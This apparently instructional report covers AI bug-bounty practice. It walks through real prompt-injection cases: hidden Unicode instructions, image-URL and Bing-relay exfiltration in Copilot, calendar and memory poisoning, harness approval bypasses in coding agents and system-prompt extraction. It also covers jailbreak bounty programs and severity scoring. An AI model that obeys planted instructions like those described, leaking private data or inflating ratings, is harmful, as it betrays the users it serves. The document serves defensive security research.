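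On July 9, 2026, OpenAI made the GPT-5.5 campaign an ongoing program, added GPT-5.6, and raised the reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000. It didn't say whether anyone had won the earlier prize. The increase might mean that nobody had succeeded and OpenAI wanted more effort, or that somebody had and it wanted to learn of other methods. OpenAI could make this clear by publishing the number of active participants and successes, which would not help an attacker.

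Snap's image-generator contest with HackerOne began when a security expert on Snap's team suggested a bounty. Ilana Arbisser, Snap's technical lead for AI safety, told SecurityInformed that the company chose a "capture the flag" contest, in which participants compete to reach set goals. She said her team had not seen anyone use this format for an image generator.

The format suits images because one harmful picture can do damage by itself, unlike most single answers about weapons. Snap therefore had less need for a universal method and could offer a prize for each kind of image it feared, which would show where its safeguards were weakest.

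The table compares what the companies have published.

| Program | Target | Goal | Results published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2024 | Prototype classifiers | Ten CBRN questions | Yes, in detail |
| Anthropic, February 2025 | Public demo | Eight questions on chemical weapons | Yes, in detail |
| Anthropic, from May 2025 | Classifiers on several Claude models | Eight CBRN questions | Totals for four safeguard systems, without numbers of participants |
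| Anthropic, 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Cyber jailbreaks | None in the launch posts |
| OpenAI, 2025 | ChatGPT agent, then GPT-5 | Ten biological and chemical questions | None in its announcements |
| OpenAI, 2026 | GPT-5.5, then GPT-5.6 | Five biological questions for GPT-5.5 | None in its announcements |
| Snap, by early 2024 | Image generator | Specific kinds of harmful image | None in SecurityInformed's account |

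## Looking for faults in an AI feature

Unlike a jailbreak test, an ordinary bounty program sets no fixed goal. Researchers get a product and a set of rules, and have to work out what could go wrong. Experienced researchers start by studying the software around the model to learn what the model can read, what it can do and whose permissions it uses. They spend little time on clever prompt wording at this stage.

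### Mapping the feature

Thacker (2025), a full-time bounty researcher also known as rez0, first lists the data that reaches the model, such as web pages, images, emails and stored documents, and asks which of it an outsider can change. Next he looks for ways that data could leave, such as an image that the app loads from another server or a tool that sends email. He then tests for particular faults, starting with familiar web application faults.

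The risk depends on how easily hostile text can get in and what it can cause afterwards. Thacker compares a chatbot with no tools to a program that reads server logs and opens tickets for engineers. The chatbot is hard to attack because the user would have to paste in the hostile text, and the worst result is a misleading answer. The log reader is also hard to reach, since the attacker has to trigger an error that records the text, but it is the better target because a successful attack creates tickets inside the company.

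The "lethal trifecta" (Willison, 2025) is the combination of access to private data, exposure to hostile text, and a way to send data out. A feature with all three deserves attention first. But checking for these only identifies the risk of data theft, and an assistant that can delete files is dangerous even if it can't send anything out.

HackerOne's own assistant, Hai, is a good example. According to HackerOne's *Hai Security & Trust*, Hai reads vulnerability reports, fetches related records with the permissions of the person asking, and by default needs a person's approval before it changes data or sends a message. Strangers write the reports and can put hostile text in them. A researcher might test whether Hai ever fetches a record that the user isn't allowed to open, or whether a stranger's report can distort Hai's advice.

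Thacker and Hazem Elsayad, a security engineer, found a fault of the latter kind and reported it in February 2024, according to Gray Swan, an AI security company. In *Discovering an Invisible Prompt Injection in HackerOne's GenAI*, Matthews (2024) explains that their test report described a fault that would normally be rated medium and included instructions in characters people can't see. Hai rated the fault critical and produced an argument for a high reward. In response, HackerOne gave Hai further instructions, including one not to trust such text blindly.

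No permission check had failed, because Hai was supposed to read the report and give an opinion on it. But an ordinary input filter would have stopped the hidden text. Elsayad's employer, Cyrex, suggests removing every character outside the basic English set, but that would also destroy a report written in Japanese. The researcher Johann Rehberger advised Amazon in July 2025 to fix the same weakness in its coding assistant by removing or neutralising only the invisible characters, according to Embrace The Red's *Amazon Q Developer for VS Code Vulnerable to Invisible Prompt Injection*. Sourcegraph has fixed this weakness in its coding agent, according to Embrace The Red's *Amp Code*. Visible text might still sway the model, but a human reviewer can read it.

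### Finding a way in

Emails, web pages and shared files are the obvious places to plant text, so vendors have probably checked them. The security company Tenable found two less obvious places in Google's products. Gemini Cloud Assist summarised server logs, which can include text from anyone who contacts the server. Gemini's search personalisation read the user's search history, and a hostile website could add entries to it.

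Some features can also be reached in several ways, with different checks on each. SecurityInfoWatch's *Retailer's AI Shopping Assistant Found Vulnerable to Five-Stage Exploit Chain* reports that researchers at Rein Security examined a large retailer's shopping assistant in March 2026. They started with its product comparisons because these fetched pages from outside websites, then studied the app's network traffic to see where requests went. The chat box had a filter meant to keep conversations on shopping, but the app's ordinary search field reached the assistant with weaker filtering. Rein doesn't name the retailer, so outsiders can't check the finding. Still, inconsistent checks are a common fault in ordinary software, and a researcher can look for them in any assistant.

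Researchers also try old faults on related products. Dolev Taler of Varonis, another security company, found a fault called Reprompt in the consumer version of Microsoft Copilot. According to The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox*, Microsoft received the report in August 2025 and patched the fault in January 2026. The same entry point also worked in the business version, which surprised Taler because he expected stronger protection there.

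### What Google's live events turned up

Google has invited small groups of researchers to test AI features alongside its own engineers. *We Hacked Google A.I. for $50,000* (Carta, 2024) describes the 2023 event, which had fewer than 20 places. The engineers could look at the source code and tell researchers whether an idea was worth pursuing. When one researcher, Thacker, asked how a service signed its requests, an engineer checked and found that the signing key was a plain sentence written into the code. Google paid $1,000 for this finding, although the researchers had only asked a question.

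That service belonged to Google's cloud console, which had gained new AI features. It processed every copy of a signature in a request, however many there were. The researchers asked permission before testing large numbers of copies. A request with ten copies took about a second and one with a million took 109 seconds, so an attacker could have tied up the servers. This was a known type of web fault, unrelated to how a model behaves.

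For the 2024 event, Carta and his colleague Justin Gardner received early access to a version of Gemini that could run Python code in a sandbox. In *We hacked Google's A.I Gemini and leaked its source code*, Carta (2025) says that they followed a Google employee's suggestion and looked for confidential material inside the sandbox instead of trying to escape it. They found Google source code, but the security team had approved its release. They also found confidential files that described how Google classifies user data and handles credentials, though the files held no user data. An automated build step had added these files unnecessarily. Google had reviewed the sandbox's contents before release but evidently missed them. An automated search of the finished program for confidential files could have caught them.

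According to Carta's account, the team also suspected that planted text could influence Gemini's planning and get their code into a sandbox with access to more Google services. This sometimes seemed to work, but Google's staff found that the internal function the team hoped to reach was not available from there. Without that help, the team might have spent much longer on the idea.

### From chatbots to agents

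Many researchers spent 2023 and 2024 on jailbreaks, Google noted in its review of the first year of its AI bounty, but some were already looking for ways to extract private data. In September 2023, Google let Bard, the chatbot it later renamed Gemini, read users' Gmail, Docs and Drive. Thacker alerted his colleagues 20 minutes after Google announced the change. Carta and Gardner soon got Bard to send the text of an email to an outside server, and Google paid them $20,000. Thacker, Rehberger and Kai Greshake independently found a similar fault using Google Docs.

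Researchers changed targets largely because the products changed. A chatbot with no private data can embarrass its vendor, but connecting it to a mailbox adds the risk that it will leak email. By 2026, many assistants could also write files, run commands and work on code repositories. In July of that year, *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reported that four teams had broken AI agents in four different ways within ten days. Published cases show that agents had become a major target, but they can't show how researchers divide their time because they favour dramatic findings.

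*An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes how Elad Meged of Novee Security tested coding agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. He focused on the harness, the software that turns a model's output into commands and applies approval rules. In his attack on Anthropic's agent, an outsider submitted a proposed code change with commands in its description. The harness approved a command because it looked safe, then posted the output publicly by default. Either decision would have been reasonable alone, but together they published secrets. Anthropic could have prevented this loss by keeping secrets away from any agent that reads text from strangers.

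### Data that leaves through images and links

Chat windows often display images in the model's answers. The user's browser requests each image from the address in the answer, and the owner of the server can read any data in that address. If planted text gets the model to put part of an email into an image address, the browser sends that part to the server as soon as the answer appears. A link can carry data in the same way, but the user usually has to click it.

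EchoLeak was a similar leak in Microsoft 365 Copilot. An attacker could steal company data by sending an email, without the victim clicking anything. Aim Labs reported it to Microsoft in January 2025, and Microsoft finished the patch in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* gives its severity as 9.3 out of 10 and reports that Microsoft fixed it on its own side, so customers didn't need to do anything. Aim Labs called EchoLeak the first zero-click AI vulnerability, but Willison had already seen versions of its data-theft method in about a dozen products.

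A vendor can repair a hosted service for everyone at once, but people who install an agent themselves need to know that their version is faulty. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties* reports that the three vendors paid bounties for a group of agent faults without publishing an advisory or a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. Users of old versions might never have heard about the faults.

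In June 2025, Omer Mayraz of Legit Security found a leak in GitHub Copilot Chat, which answers questions about code. An outsider could put a hidden comment in a proposed code change. When another user asked Copilot about the change, Copilot followed the comment's instructions and leaked material from that user's private repositories. Legit Security's *CamoLeak* says the demonstration exposed the description of an unfixed vulnerability, and SecurityWeek's *GitHub Copilot Chat Flaw Leaked Data From Private Repositories* adds that access keys for Amazon's cloud leaked too. Mayraz reported the fault through HackerOne, and by August 14 GitHub had stopped Copilot Chat from displaying images, a fix that is less convenient for users but works regardless of what text Copilot reads.

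GitHub already had a defence against such leaks. Its content security policy, which lists the sites a browser may load material from, blocked images from unknown servers. But it allowed GitHub's own image service, which fetches pictures from outside sites, and Mayraz found a way to pass data through it. Google's policy for Bard had a similar weakness in 2023, because it approved a Google domain where cloud customers can run their own servers. A researcher who finds such a policy should therefore check whether anything on the approved sites will pass requests to an outsider.

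Google's business product Gemini Enterprise also had an image leak, called GeminiJack. Noma Labs reported it in June 2025, and Google resolved it by November, according to the trade publication SC Media.

### One leak, step by step

SearchLeak, a 2026 fault in Microsoft 365 Copilot's search for businesses, was a serious weakness made up of several small ones. Taler (2026) explains in *SearchLeak* how he and his colleagues at Varonis combined them. The table adds the ordinary control that could have interrupted the attack at each step.

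| Step | What happened | Ordinary control |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | The victim clicked a link to a real Microsoft page, and Copilot treated the search text in the link as instructions | Ask the user to confirm a search that arrives in a link |
| Model's decision | Copilot searched the victim's mailbox and put an email's subject line into an image address | None that is reliable, though narrower access would reduce the loss |
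| Display | The browser requested the image while the answer was still arriving, before Microsoft's filter had made it harmless | Filter each part of the answer before displaying it |
| Loss | The request went to Bing, an approved site, which contacted the attacker's server and passed on the subject line | Don't approve sites that will fetch any address they receive |

A leaked subject line can contain a login code that is still valid for several minutes. Copilot could also search the victim's calendar and any company files the victim could access.

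Permission checks didn't help, because Copilot was acting for the victim, who was allowed to read all of this. Security engineers call a program a confused deputy when it uses its legitimate powers for someone who lacks them. Many faults in assistants have this form, so a researcher should ask who the software is acting for as well as what it is allowed to open.

Taler argues that the attack depended on every weakness it exploited. If so, fixing either the filter or the list of approved sites would have stopped it, even if Copilot had still followed the instructions in the link. But if a vendor fixes only one weakness, the others remain, and another researcher may find a different way to complete the attack.

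Microsoft assigned the fault a CVE on June 4, 2026, and rated it critical. It fixed the fault on its own servers and said it had no evidence of malicious use. Neither Taler nor The Next Web says which of the weaknesses Microsoft fixed.

### Actions the user did not ask for

In January 2026, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that researchers at the security company Miggo had found a fault in Gemini's access to Google Calendar. Planted instructions got Gemini to create a new event containing summaries of the victim's private meetings. With some companies' settings, the attacker could see that event. Google confirmed and mitigated the fault.

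Filters for hostile prompts missed the instructions, which looked like something a user might request. A confirmation step could have caught the action if it had shown the event's contents and who could see them. A button labeled only "Create event?" would have helped little. Google could also have made events that Gemini creates private by default.

The data leaked through the calendar event. Tenable (2026) found that data could also leak through a shared Gemini canvas, a workspace that several people can open. If a victim sent any message to an assistant under the attacker's control, the victim's data could appear in the canvas. Tenable reported this on December 16, 2025, and Google awarded a bounty in January and planned a fix for March 6, about 11 weeks after the report. A researcher who finds that an app blocks outside images should also check every shared place where the assistant can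 write.

### Data that belongs to someone else

The simplest fault Carta describes from Google's 2023 event involved Bard's ability to describe pictures. Each uploaded picture had an internal address. Thacker found that he could upload a picture from one account, substitute the address of a picture from another account, and get Bard to describe the second picture. Bard could also read text in images, so the fault would have exposed the contents of a photographed letter.

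Google's server had not checked that the picture belonged to the person requesting it. This is a long-known web fault called an insecure direct object reference. Thacker didn't need a persuasive prompt to exploit it, and a better model would not have prevented it. The usual fix is an ownership check on the server, though Carta doesn't describe Google's fix.

A later fault in AgentCore, Amazon's service for running AI agents, has a documented fix. SC Media's *Amazon Bedrock agent vulnerability allowed credential theft and code access* reports that researchers at Zenity Labs showed a single prompt could get an agent to request temporary credentials from an internal Amazon service. The default permissions were so broad that these credentials also gave access to other agents' code, user sessions and stored conversations, but only within the same customer's Amazon account.

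Zenity reported the problem to Amazon in December 2025. By February 2026, Amazon had switched AgentCore to a newer version of the credential service, which blocked the known way to steal the credentials. But Amazon did not fix the excessive permissions until September, so for about seven months anyone who found another way to steal the credentials could still have used them widely. Amazon could have avoided most of the loss from the start by giving each agent access only to its own data.

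### Output that other software trusts

Model output can be dangerous when other software acts on it without checking it. In 2026, researchers at Pillar Security found such a fault in Antigravity, Google's AI tool for developers. According to CyberScoop, combining prompt injection with the tool's ability to create files let an attacker run code remotely. Google has since patched the fault. Cursor, another AI code editor, had a critical fault with the same result, listed as CVE-2026-22708 (The Hacker News, 2026).

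The usual safeguard is to treat the model's output as if a stranger had typed it. A file name or command from the model should pass the same checks as one from a web form, and the program that uses it should have as few permissions as possible. Developers may forget this because the text comes from inside their own product, but if the model has just read a stranger's web page, the stranger may in effect have written part of the output.

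AI products can also contain faults of this type that don't involve a model. *XSS in Firebase Studio (Awarded $7500, Deprecated)* (ndevtk, 2026) reports that Google awarded $7,500 for script injection in its AI app-building tool. In script injection, a page runs an attacker's code, and web researchers were looking for it long before chat assistants existed.

### Instructions that stay in memory

Some assistants save facts about a user for later conversations. If text planted in an email gets into that memory, it can affect answers long after the user has deleted the email.

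The security company Radware found a set of faults in ChatGPT and named them ZombieAgent. TechRadar's *This 'ZombieAgent' zero click vulnerability allows for silent account takeover* explains that hidden instructions in an email or file could leak data from services connected to ChatGPT. One version stored an instruction in ChatGPT's memory so it would persist, and another used the victim's inbox to spread. OpenAI fixed the problem on December 16, 2025, but Radware did not explain how.

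In *Google paid me $15,000 for this Prompt Injection bug*, the researcher Behi describes having earlier planted false information in Gemini's memory through an email, for which Google paid $1,337. Behi had never found a prompt injection before but had experience with Google's services, and needed only a few hours of testing.

A researcher can check for this kind of fault by deleting the hostile email, starting a new conversation and seeing whether the effect remains. Vendors can use a defence from ordinary software by recording where each saved item came from. An assistant could then save content from an email only if the user approves it, and the user could later find and delete whatever a suspicious message had added.

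### Leaked system prompts

Documented fixes for leaked system prompts are harder to find, probably because several vendors don't regard the leak as a fault. The Hacker News describes how the security company Praetorian got an assistant with no open chat to write its system prompt into form fields. The article names neither the product nor a fix. Praetorian's broader point is that restricting the chat window doesn't protect information that the model can write somewhere else.

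A system prompt is often more useful to researchers as a guide than as a finding to report. Thacker tries to obtain it early because it may reveal what the app can do. If the prompt mentions a tool for issuing refunds, for instance, he knows to test whether one customer can get a refund on another's order, which would make a much stronger report than the prompt itself.

### Familiar faults and new ones

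To separate familiar faults from new ones, a tester can imagine a model that never obeys text planted by an attacker and ask what would still be wrong.

| Case | If the model ignored planted text | Main repair |
|---|---|---|
| Bard's pictures | The fault remains | Ownership check |
| Amazon AgentCore | The fault remains if the attacker can prompt the agent directly | Safer credentials and narrower permissions |
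| GitHub Copilot Chat and SearchLeak | The attack fails, but the weaknesses in the display remain | Safer handling of images |
| Gemini's calendar | The attack fails | Confirmation and private events |
| HackerOne's Hai | The attack fails | Filtering hidden text, and human judgment |

Familiar faults are common partly because most of an AI feature is ordinary software. It has accounts, databases, web pages and permissions, and developers make the usual mistakes with them. A model can also make an old mistake easier to exploit. In SearchLeak, Bing would fetch any address, which became much more dangerous once a model could put private data into the address.

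Many of the people searching for faults come from web security, and Thacker advises beginners to learn it before they try to attack AI applications, so they will naturally find the faults they already know how to recognise.

Bounty rules also affect which faults get recorded. Most vendors reward bugs that give access to someone else's data or account, so researchers look for missing checks that would let an attacker use a model's odd answer to get that access. The list of rewarded bugs therefore probably makes AI faults look more like familiar security bugs than they are.

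Thacker gives two examples with no obvious counterpart in web security: a carmaker's chatbot that agrees to sell a truck for one dollar, and an airline's chatbot that wrongly tells a customer he is entitled to a refund. In both cases the software may work exactly as its developers intended. The company can stop the chatbot from completing a sale, but it can't guarantee that the chatbot will never promise one. Hai's inflated severity rating was a similar failure, since the harm would come from someone following bad advice.

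Meged's work on Anthropic's coding agent shows that ordinary controls can also fall short when an agent has many ways to act. He reported several faults, and Anthropic paid him and patched each one. But he learned from each patch where the new boundary was and found another way around it. By the last round, he was recovering secrets without any connection to an outside server. Meged doesn't blame careless engineering. He says the pipeline already had dozens of checks.

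Google responded differently when Meged found that its Gemini command-line tool did not enforce a restriction the operator had set. It published an advisory with the highest possible severity score and described the change as an update to the tool's "trust model". Meged prefers this response because it treats the fault as a design problem. A vendor that receives several reports about the same part of an agent should probably do the same and reconsider what that part is allowed to do.

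## Proving a fault and grading its severity

A researcher who gets an assistant to leak a calendar entry once has seen a fault, but the vendor's staff may not see it when they repeat her steps. In her report, she has to explain how to reproduce the fault, state how often it occurs and show what harm it does. The staff then grade its severity, and the grade can depend heavily on the scheme they use.

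### What a convincing report contains

Suppose an outsider sends a calendar invitation with a hostile instruction in its description. The victim asks the assistant what is on the calendar tomorrow. The assistant reads the invitation and leaks the title of a different appointment to the outsider's server through an image URL.

A good report of this fault might contain the following:

| Item | Example |
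|---|---|
| Product, model and version | The web version of the assistant, with the model name from its menu |
| Date and time | October 5, 2026, 14:00 to 15:10 UTC |
| Full context | The invitation, the victim's question, the account settings, the connected services, and whether memory was on |
| Attempts and successes | 20 new conversations, 15 leaks |
| Comparison | 20 conversations with a harmless invitation, no leaks |
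| Harm | An invented title from the researcher's test account reached her own server |
| Proposed fix | Stop loading images from unknown servers |

Vendors often change the model behind a product, so the version and date matter. They can even determine whether a report qualifies. In its private program for biological jailbreaks, OpenAI set a date after which it would accept reports only about GPT-5.6. HackerOne advises customers to freeze non-critical updates while a bounty runs and to announce emergency patches with a timestamp and version. A vendor could freeze updates for a two-week challenge, but probably not for a popular assistant with a permanent bounty.

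The runs with a harmless invitation show that the hostile text causes the leak. OpenAI wants this kind of evidence. According to Help Net Security, the company pays more for high-quality reports and says a reliable proof of concept helps engineers by isolating the bug and showing when it can be exploited and what impact it has.

The assistant's own account of what it did is poor evidence, because it may report sending an appointment when it sent nothing, or it may invent a plausible one. The researcher can rule out both by using a random string as the appointment's title and checking that the same string reaches her server. She should also confirm that the outsider's account can't open the victim's calendar directly.

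Proposing a specific fix helps too, because OpenAI's safety program, according to ITPro, does not reward requests for general product improvements. Advice to make the model better at ignoring hostile invitations might count as such a request, whereas an engineer can implement and test a block on images from unknown servers. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* says the program's top reward is for consistently reproducible, high-severity reports that recommend steps or mitigations.

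### What the 50% rule requires

When a researcher reports that outside text can hijack a victim's agent, OpenAI requires the attack to be "reproducible at least 50% of the time". OpenAI didn't specify a number of attempts when it announced the rule, so researchers have to decide how many runs will be convincing.

If an attack's true success rate is p, the chance of at least k successes in n independent attempts is:

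P(X ≥ k) = Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to n

If the true success rate is exactly 50%, the chance of eight or more successes in ten attempts is about 5.5%. Of the 1,024 equally likely sequences of results, 45 contain eight successes, 10 contain nine and 1 contains ten. The chance of 15 or more successes in 20 attempts is about 2.1%. Fifteen in 20 is therefore stronger evidence than eight in ten that the true rate is above 50%, even though 75% is lower than 80%.

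An attack that succeeds in five of ten attempts meets the rule, but its true success rate could be higher or lower than 50%. The table gives the chance that an attack would meet the rule at different true success rates.

| True success rate | At least 5 in 10 | At least 10 in 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 15% | 5% |
| 50% | 62% | 59% |
| 70% | 95% | 98% |

The middle row is a problem for honest researchers. If an attack works half the time, a reviewer who tries it ten times has a 38% chance of seeing fewer than five successes, and may reject the report. OpenAI presumably doesn't expect statistical proof that an attack works more than half the time, since that would take several hundred runs even if the true rate were 55%. A researcher with a borderline attack should either make it more reliable or submit many more than ten runs.

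A researcher must also report every run. Suppose an attack works 30% of the time, and she tries five batches of ten and submits only the best. The chance that her best batch has five or more successes is 1 − 0.85⁵, or about 56%. Stopping as soon as the count looks good also inflates the measured success rate. It is better to settle the wording of the attack and the number of attempts first, then count every run after that, including the failures. Each run should start in a new conversation, because the calculation assumes that attempts are independent, and an assistant that has leaked something once may be more likely to do so again there if the conversation continues.

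A 50% threshold can exclude dangerous attacks, because a low success rate offers little protection when invitations cost almost nothing to send. An invitation that works one time in 20 would leak about 500 appointments if an attacker sent it to 10,000 people. Sending 20 such invitations to one person would succeed at least once about 64% of the time, if the attempts were independent.

The 50% threshold saves the vendor's staff a lot of work. An attack that works half the time has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts, but one that works 5% of the time needs 59 attempts for a 95% chance. After a repair, five clean runs are fairly good evidence that the first attack no longer works, but weak evidence that the second doesn't. A better rule would keep the 50% threshold for short reports but accept a lower rate, such as six leaks in 100 attempts, if the researcher submits enough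 runs and shows that an attacker could easily repeat the attack.

### Where CVSS fits badly

HackerOne's analysts score valid reports with CVSS, which runs from 0 to 10. FIRST, the non-profit organisation that maintains it, bases the score on how easily an attacker can exploit a fault and how much the attack damages the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system. NVD's *Vulnerability Metrics*, a page from the US government's vulnerability database, gives the bands for version 3: Low up to 3.9, Medium from 4.0, High from 7.0 and Critical from 9.0.

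CVSS version 3.1 has no obvious place for an attack that works only some of the time. An attack has low complexity if the attacker can expect "repeatable success", and high complexity if success depends on conditions beyond the attacker's control. An attack that works half the time could fit either description. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023) is clearer because it excludes the number of attempts from complexity and accounts for uncertain success in a separate measure, attack requirements. Its example is an attack that depends on timing and may need several launches against one target. HackerOne's published examples still use version 3.1.

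Harmful content fits CVSS even less well. A jailbreak that produces weapons instructions may leave data and servers unaffected, so a strict reading of version 3.1 gives it a score of zero. Version 4.0 covers effects on human safety, but the analyst would still have to guess what the attacker will do with the instructions. FIRST also excludes the number of affected customers and damage to reputation from CVSS, though these often worry a vendor most about a chatbot.

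*On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks* (Mansour Bahar and Wazan, 2024) applied CVSS and three other general scoring schemes to 56 attacks on language models, including jailbreaks, prompt injections and model theft. Scores varied little between types of attack. The scores combined assessments by three language models, so some of the uniformity may come from the graders rather than the schemes. Either way, scores this similar are little help in deciding what to repair first.

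Human graders disagree as well. NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for HackerOne as of 07/10/2026* (2026) puts the alignment between HackerOne's choices and those of NIST, which runs the database, at 79.5%. For one fault, HackerOne rated the loss of confidentiality and integrity as low, while NIST rated both as high because it found no limiting factors listed. The comparison isn't specific to AI, but it shows why researchers should report both what the attacker could reach and what she could not.

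HackerOne tells customers to treat the CVSS score as a starting point, and its *Detailed Platform Standards* recommends adjusting the grade when the score doesn't match the real damage to the business. If an outsider can directly collect sensitive personal data, such as passport numbers, on a large share of a product's users, HackerOne wants the fault rated Critical whatever the CVSS score.

### Grading by example and by outcome

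HackerOne's sample severity table for AI faults uses examples instead of a formula. A fault that lets an attacker overwrite a retrieval source so that every user sees malicious content is Critical. Disclosing another user's sensitive information is normally Medium, or High if the disclosure is broad, while disclosing only the current user's information is Low.

Examples are quicker to apply than CVSS, but they leave gaps. HackerOne's table lists an assistant that reveals hidden system prompts under High, but puts prompt leaks that expose only non-sensitive information, such as the model's original instructions, under Low. An analyst therefore has to judge how sensitive the prompt is before using the table. A vendor should add examples from its own product, such as a leaked refund limit.

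Microsoft grades AI faults mainly by who is harmed and how sensitive the material is. Poisoning a model's training is Critical if the model makes decisions about other users or shows them content, but Low if it affects only the attacker. Reconstructing a confidential training record is Important, while learning only that the record was in the training data is Moderate. Stealing a model is Critical if its weights are confidential and Low if they are public.

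Microsoft counts an attack that infers hidden information only if the attacker can be sufficiently confident in the result. This is a sensible way to handle variable outputs. If half the candidate records were in the training data, a method that correctly guesses whether a record was included 51% of the time is nearly useless, because tossing a coin would do almost as well.

### The calendar leak under two schemes

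Under CVSS 3.1, the outsider in our calendar example attacks over the network and needs no account on the victim's system, but the victim has to ask the assistant a question. Only one appointment title leaks, so the loss of confidentiality is low. If we treat the calendar and the assistant as one system and the attack as repeatable, the standard weights give:

Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.62 ≈ 2.84

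Impact = 6.42 × 0.22 ≈ 1.41

The sum is 4.25, which CVSS rounds up to 4.3, a Medium. Other reasonable assumptions change the result:

| What the report shows | Score | Band |
|---|---|---|
| One title leaks, and the grader treats chance as high complexity | 3.1 | Low |
| One title leaks, and the attack is repeatable | 4.3 | Medium |
| The outsider can get the whole calendar | 6.5 | Medium |
| The outsider can get the whole calendar, and the victim does nothing | 7.5 | High |

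Microsoft would rate the fault much higher, as Important if the victim's question counts as user interaction and Critical if it doesn't. The fault is probably Critical, because the victim clicked nothing suspicious and Microsoft gives "zero click" as its example of no interaction.

The schemes differ because CVSS gives a lower score when little data leaks, while Microsoft's category for prompt injection depends only on whose data leaks and what the victim has to do. Microsoft also considers ease of exploitation, so it might rate an unreliable attack one level lower. HackerOne's sample table is consistent with CVSS and would probably rate the fault Medium.

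Microsoft's grade seems closer to the danger if the outsider can choose which appointment leaks. The researcher can check this by filling her test calendar with invented appointments and trying to retrieve a particular one. If she can retrieve whichever one she chooses, she has good grounds to argue that the loss of confidentiality is high. The test takes a few minutes and could raise the CVSS score from 4.3 to 6.5.

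### Anthropic's scale for cyber jailbreaks

Anthropic has proposed a separate scale, Cyber Jailbreak Severity, for jailbreaks that get a model to help with hacking, and calls it an early draft. According to Quartz (2026), Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies are helping to develop it, and Amazon's researchers found the jailbreak that led to the suspension of Claude Fable 5.

The scale has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. A grader scores the jailbreak on four measures:

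- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available. Output that an expert has to sift for the few correct answers scores lower.
- **Breadth:** how many different targets or hacking tasks the method works on. A method that works on only one vulnerability scores zero.
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort and skill it takes to turn the known method into a working attack.
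- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could obtain the method. A public jailbreak gets the full score, and one that took months of specialist work or that a trusted researcher has kept confidential gets zero.

If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is graded CJS-0. Otherwise the grader adds the four scores to get a provisional level. Anthropic can raise that level but cannot lower it. It may raise the level if, for example, the jailbreak has revealed a severe new vulnerability in widely used software or can't be fixed soon.

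Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a serious vulnerability that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find it then would have been severe, because Anthropic assumes that no other tool could have found it. The same jailbreak would score zero today, since every scanner detects Log4Shell.

This is a better measure of danger than counting forbidden answers. The Spanish blog El lado del mal similarly notes that many papers on jailbreaks test them only against standard sets of blocked prompts. But under this measure, a grade can fall while a report waits for triage because a competitor has released a better model. Anthropic should grade a jailbreak as of the day it receives the report, and note separately if the danger has since fallen.

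Discoverability is the weakest part of the scale for a bounty, because a researcher who keeps her method confidential receives a lower score than one who posts it online. The measure does help a company or government decide how urgently to respond, since a public jailbreak needs a faster response than a secret one. Anthropic hasn't said that rewards will follow the scale. If they do, Anthropic should leave discoverability out of the calculation, or it will pay researchers less for keeping their methods confidential, as it asks them to.

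The ban on lowering a level also means Anthropic can't correct a level that is too high. Because the grader adds the scores, a well-known and easy jailbreak could receive a higher level than its small capability gain deserves. But the ban prevents a company from downgrading an embarrassing finding, which probably matters more while Anthropic is grading its own models.

### Why programs reject reports

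HackerOne's standards offer a practical test for duplicate reports, which is whether the fix planned for the first report would also resolve the second. If a vendor plans to stop a hostile calendar invitation by blocking images from unknown servers, a second invitation that differs only in wording is a duplicate, because the same fix stops both. An invitation that gets the assistant to email the appointment to an outsider needs a different fix and should count as a new fault. The test works poorly when the only planned fix is to retrain the model, since almost any prompt injection could then be a duplicate of any other.

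Once a vendor has marked a report resolved, HackerOne treats a bypass of the fix as a new fault that deserves its own reward. A vendor that only blocks the wording in the first report may therefore have to pay again for the next wording, which gives it a reason to fix the underlying weakness. HackerOne forbids researchers from saving up bypasses for later.

A vendor may reply that the assistant behaved as intended. For instance, if the victim had already shared a calendar with an outsider, the assistant revealed nothing the outsider couldn't see. The researcher can prevent this misunderstanding by including the sharing settings in the report and quoting any documentation that promises different behavior.

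A prompt injection in an invitation that only makes the assistant add a joke to its summary will normally be rejected because it harms nobody. The researcher may still combine the injection with a second weakness, as Varonis did in SearchLeak. HackerOne tells programs to grade such a chain by its overall impact, even if one of the faults is already known or out of scope.

Staff who can't reproduce a reported attack can often rule out bad luck by calculating how likely their failures were. If an attack really works 75% of the time, five attempts in a row will all fail only about once in a thousand times. A reviewer who sees five failures after a report of 15 successes in 20 should suspect a difference in the model, the account or the settings, and ask the researcher to run the attack again that day before closing the report.

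## Setting rewards and sorting the reports

Once a vendor has graded a fault, it decides how much to pay. Most programs publish ranges or maximums, so a researcher learns the exact amount only after triage. The size of the rewards also affects how many reports a program receives. In 2026 the number of reports grew so quickly that the platforms began to limit who could submit them.

### How a program arrives at a price

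Programs usually base rewards on the harm an attacker could have done, and Google also considers how important the product is. According to SecurityWeek, an attack that changes a victim's account or data earns up to $20,000 in a flagship product and up to $15,000 in a standard one. A leak of sensitive data earns up to $15,000 in either, and up to $10,000 in Google's lesser AI integrations.

Rewards are only roughly proportional to harm. Google pays at most $5,000 for a report of model theft, according to Expert Insights' *Google Launches AI Vulnerability Reward Program With Payouts Up To $30,000*, although its best models must be among the most valuable things it owns. Mozilla's 0DIN offers $15,000 to anyone who extracts a model's parameters. Google may expect model-theft reports to involve only a small part of a model, and it might pay more under another program for a way to break into the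 servers that store the whole model.

A price also has to repay the researcher's time, including the time she spends on reports that earn nothing:

Expected hourly pay = (chance of a reward × size of the reward) ÷ hours per report

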